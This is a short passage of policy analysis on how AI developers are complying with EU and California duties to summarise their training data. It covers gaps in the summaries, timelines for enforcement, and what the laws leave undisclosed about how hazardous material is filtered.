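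The largest developers have so far not met the expectation that their documents would be complete. They leave out information that the EU form explicitly requires, and California's law requires little precision. The best summaries came mostly from developers who were already unusually open, so they are weak evidence that a legal duty can make a secretive company disclose useful information.

It is unsettled whether the laws change developers' decisions about data. No study has compared what developers collected or removed before and after the duties began. EU enforcement began only four months ago, summaries for older models aren't due until August 2027, and the courts may still limit California's law.

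The laws' effect on harm is also unclear, and better compliance alone may not reveal it. Researchers would need to know what hazardous material a developer looked for, how much it removed, and what the finished model could still do. Neither law clearly requires developers to publish any of this.
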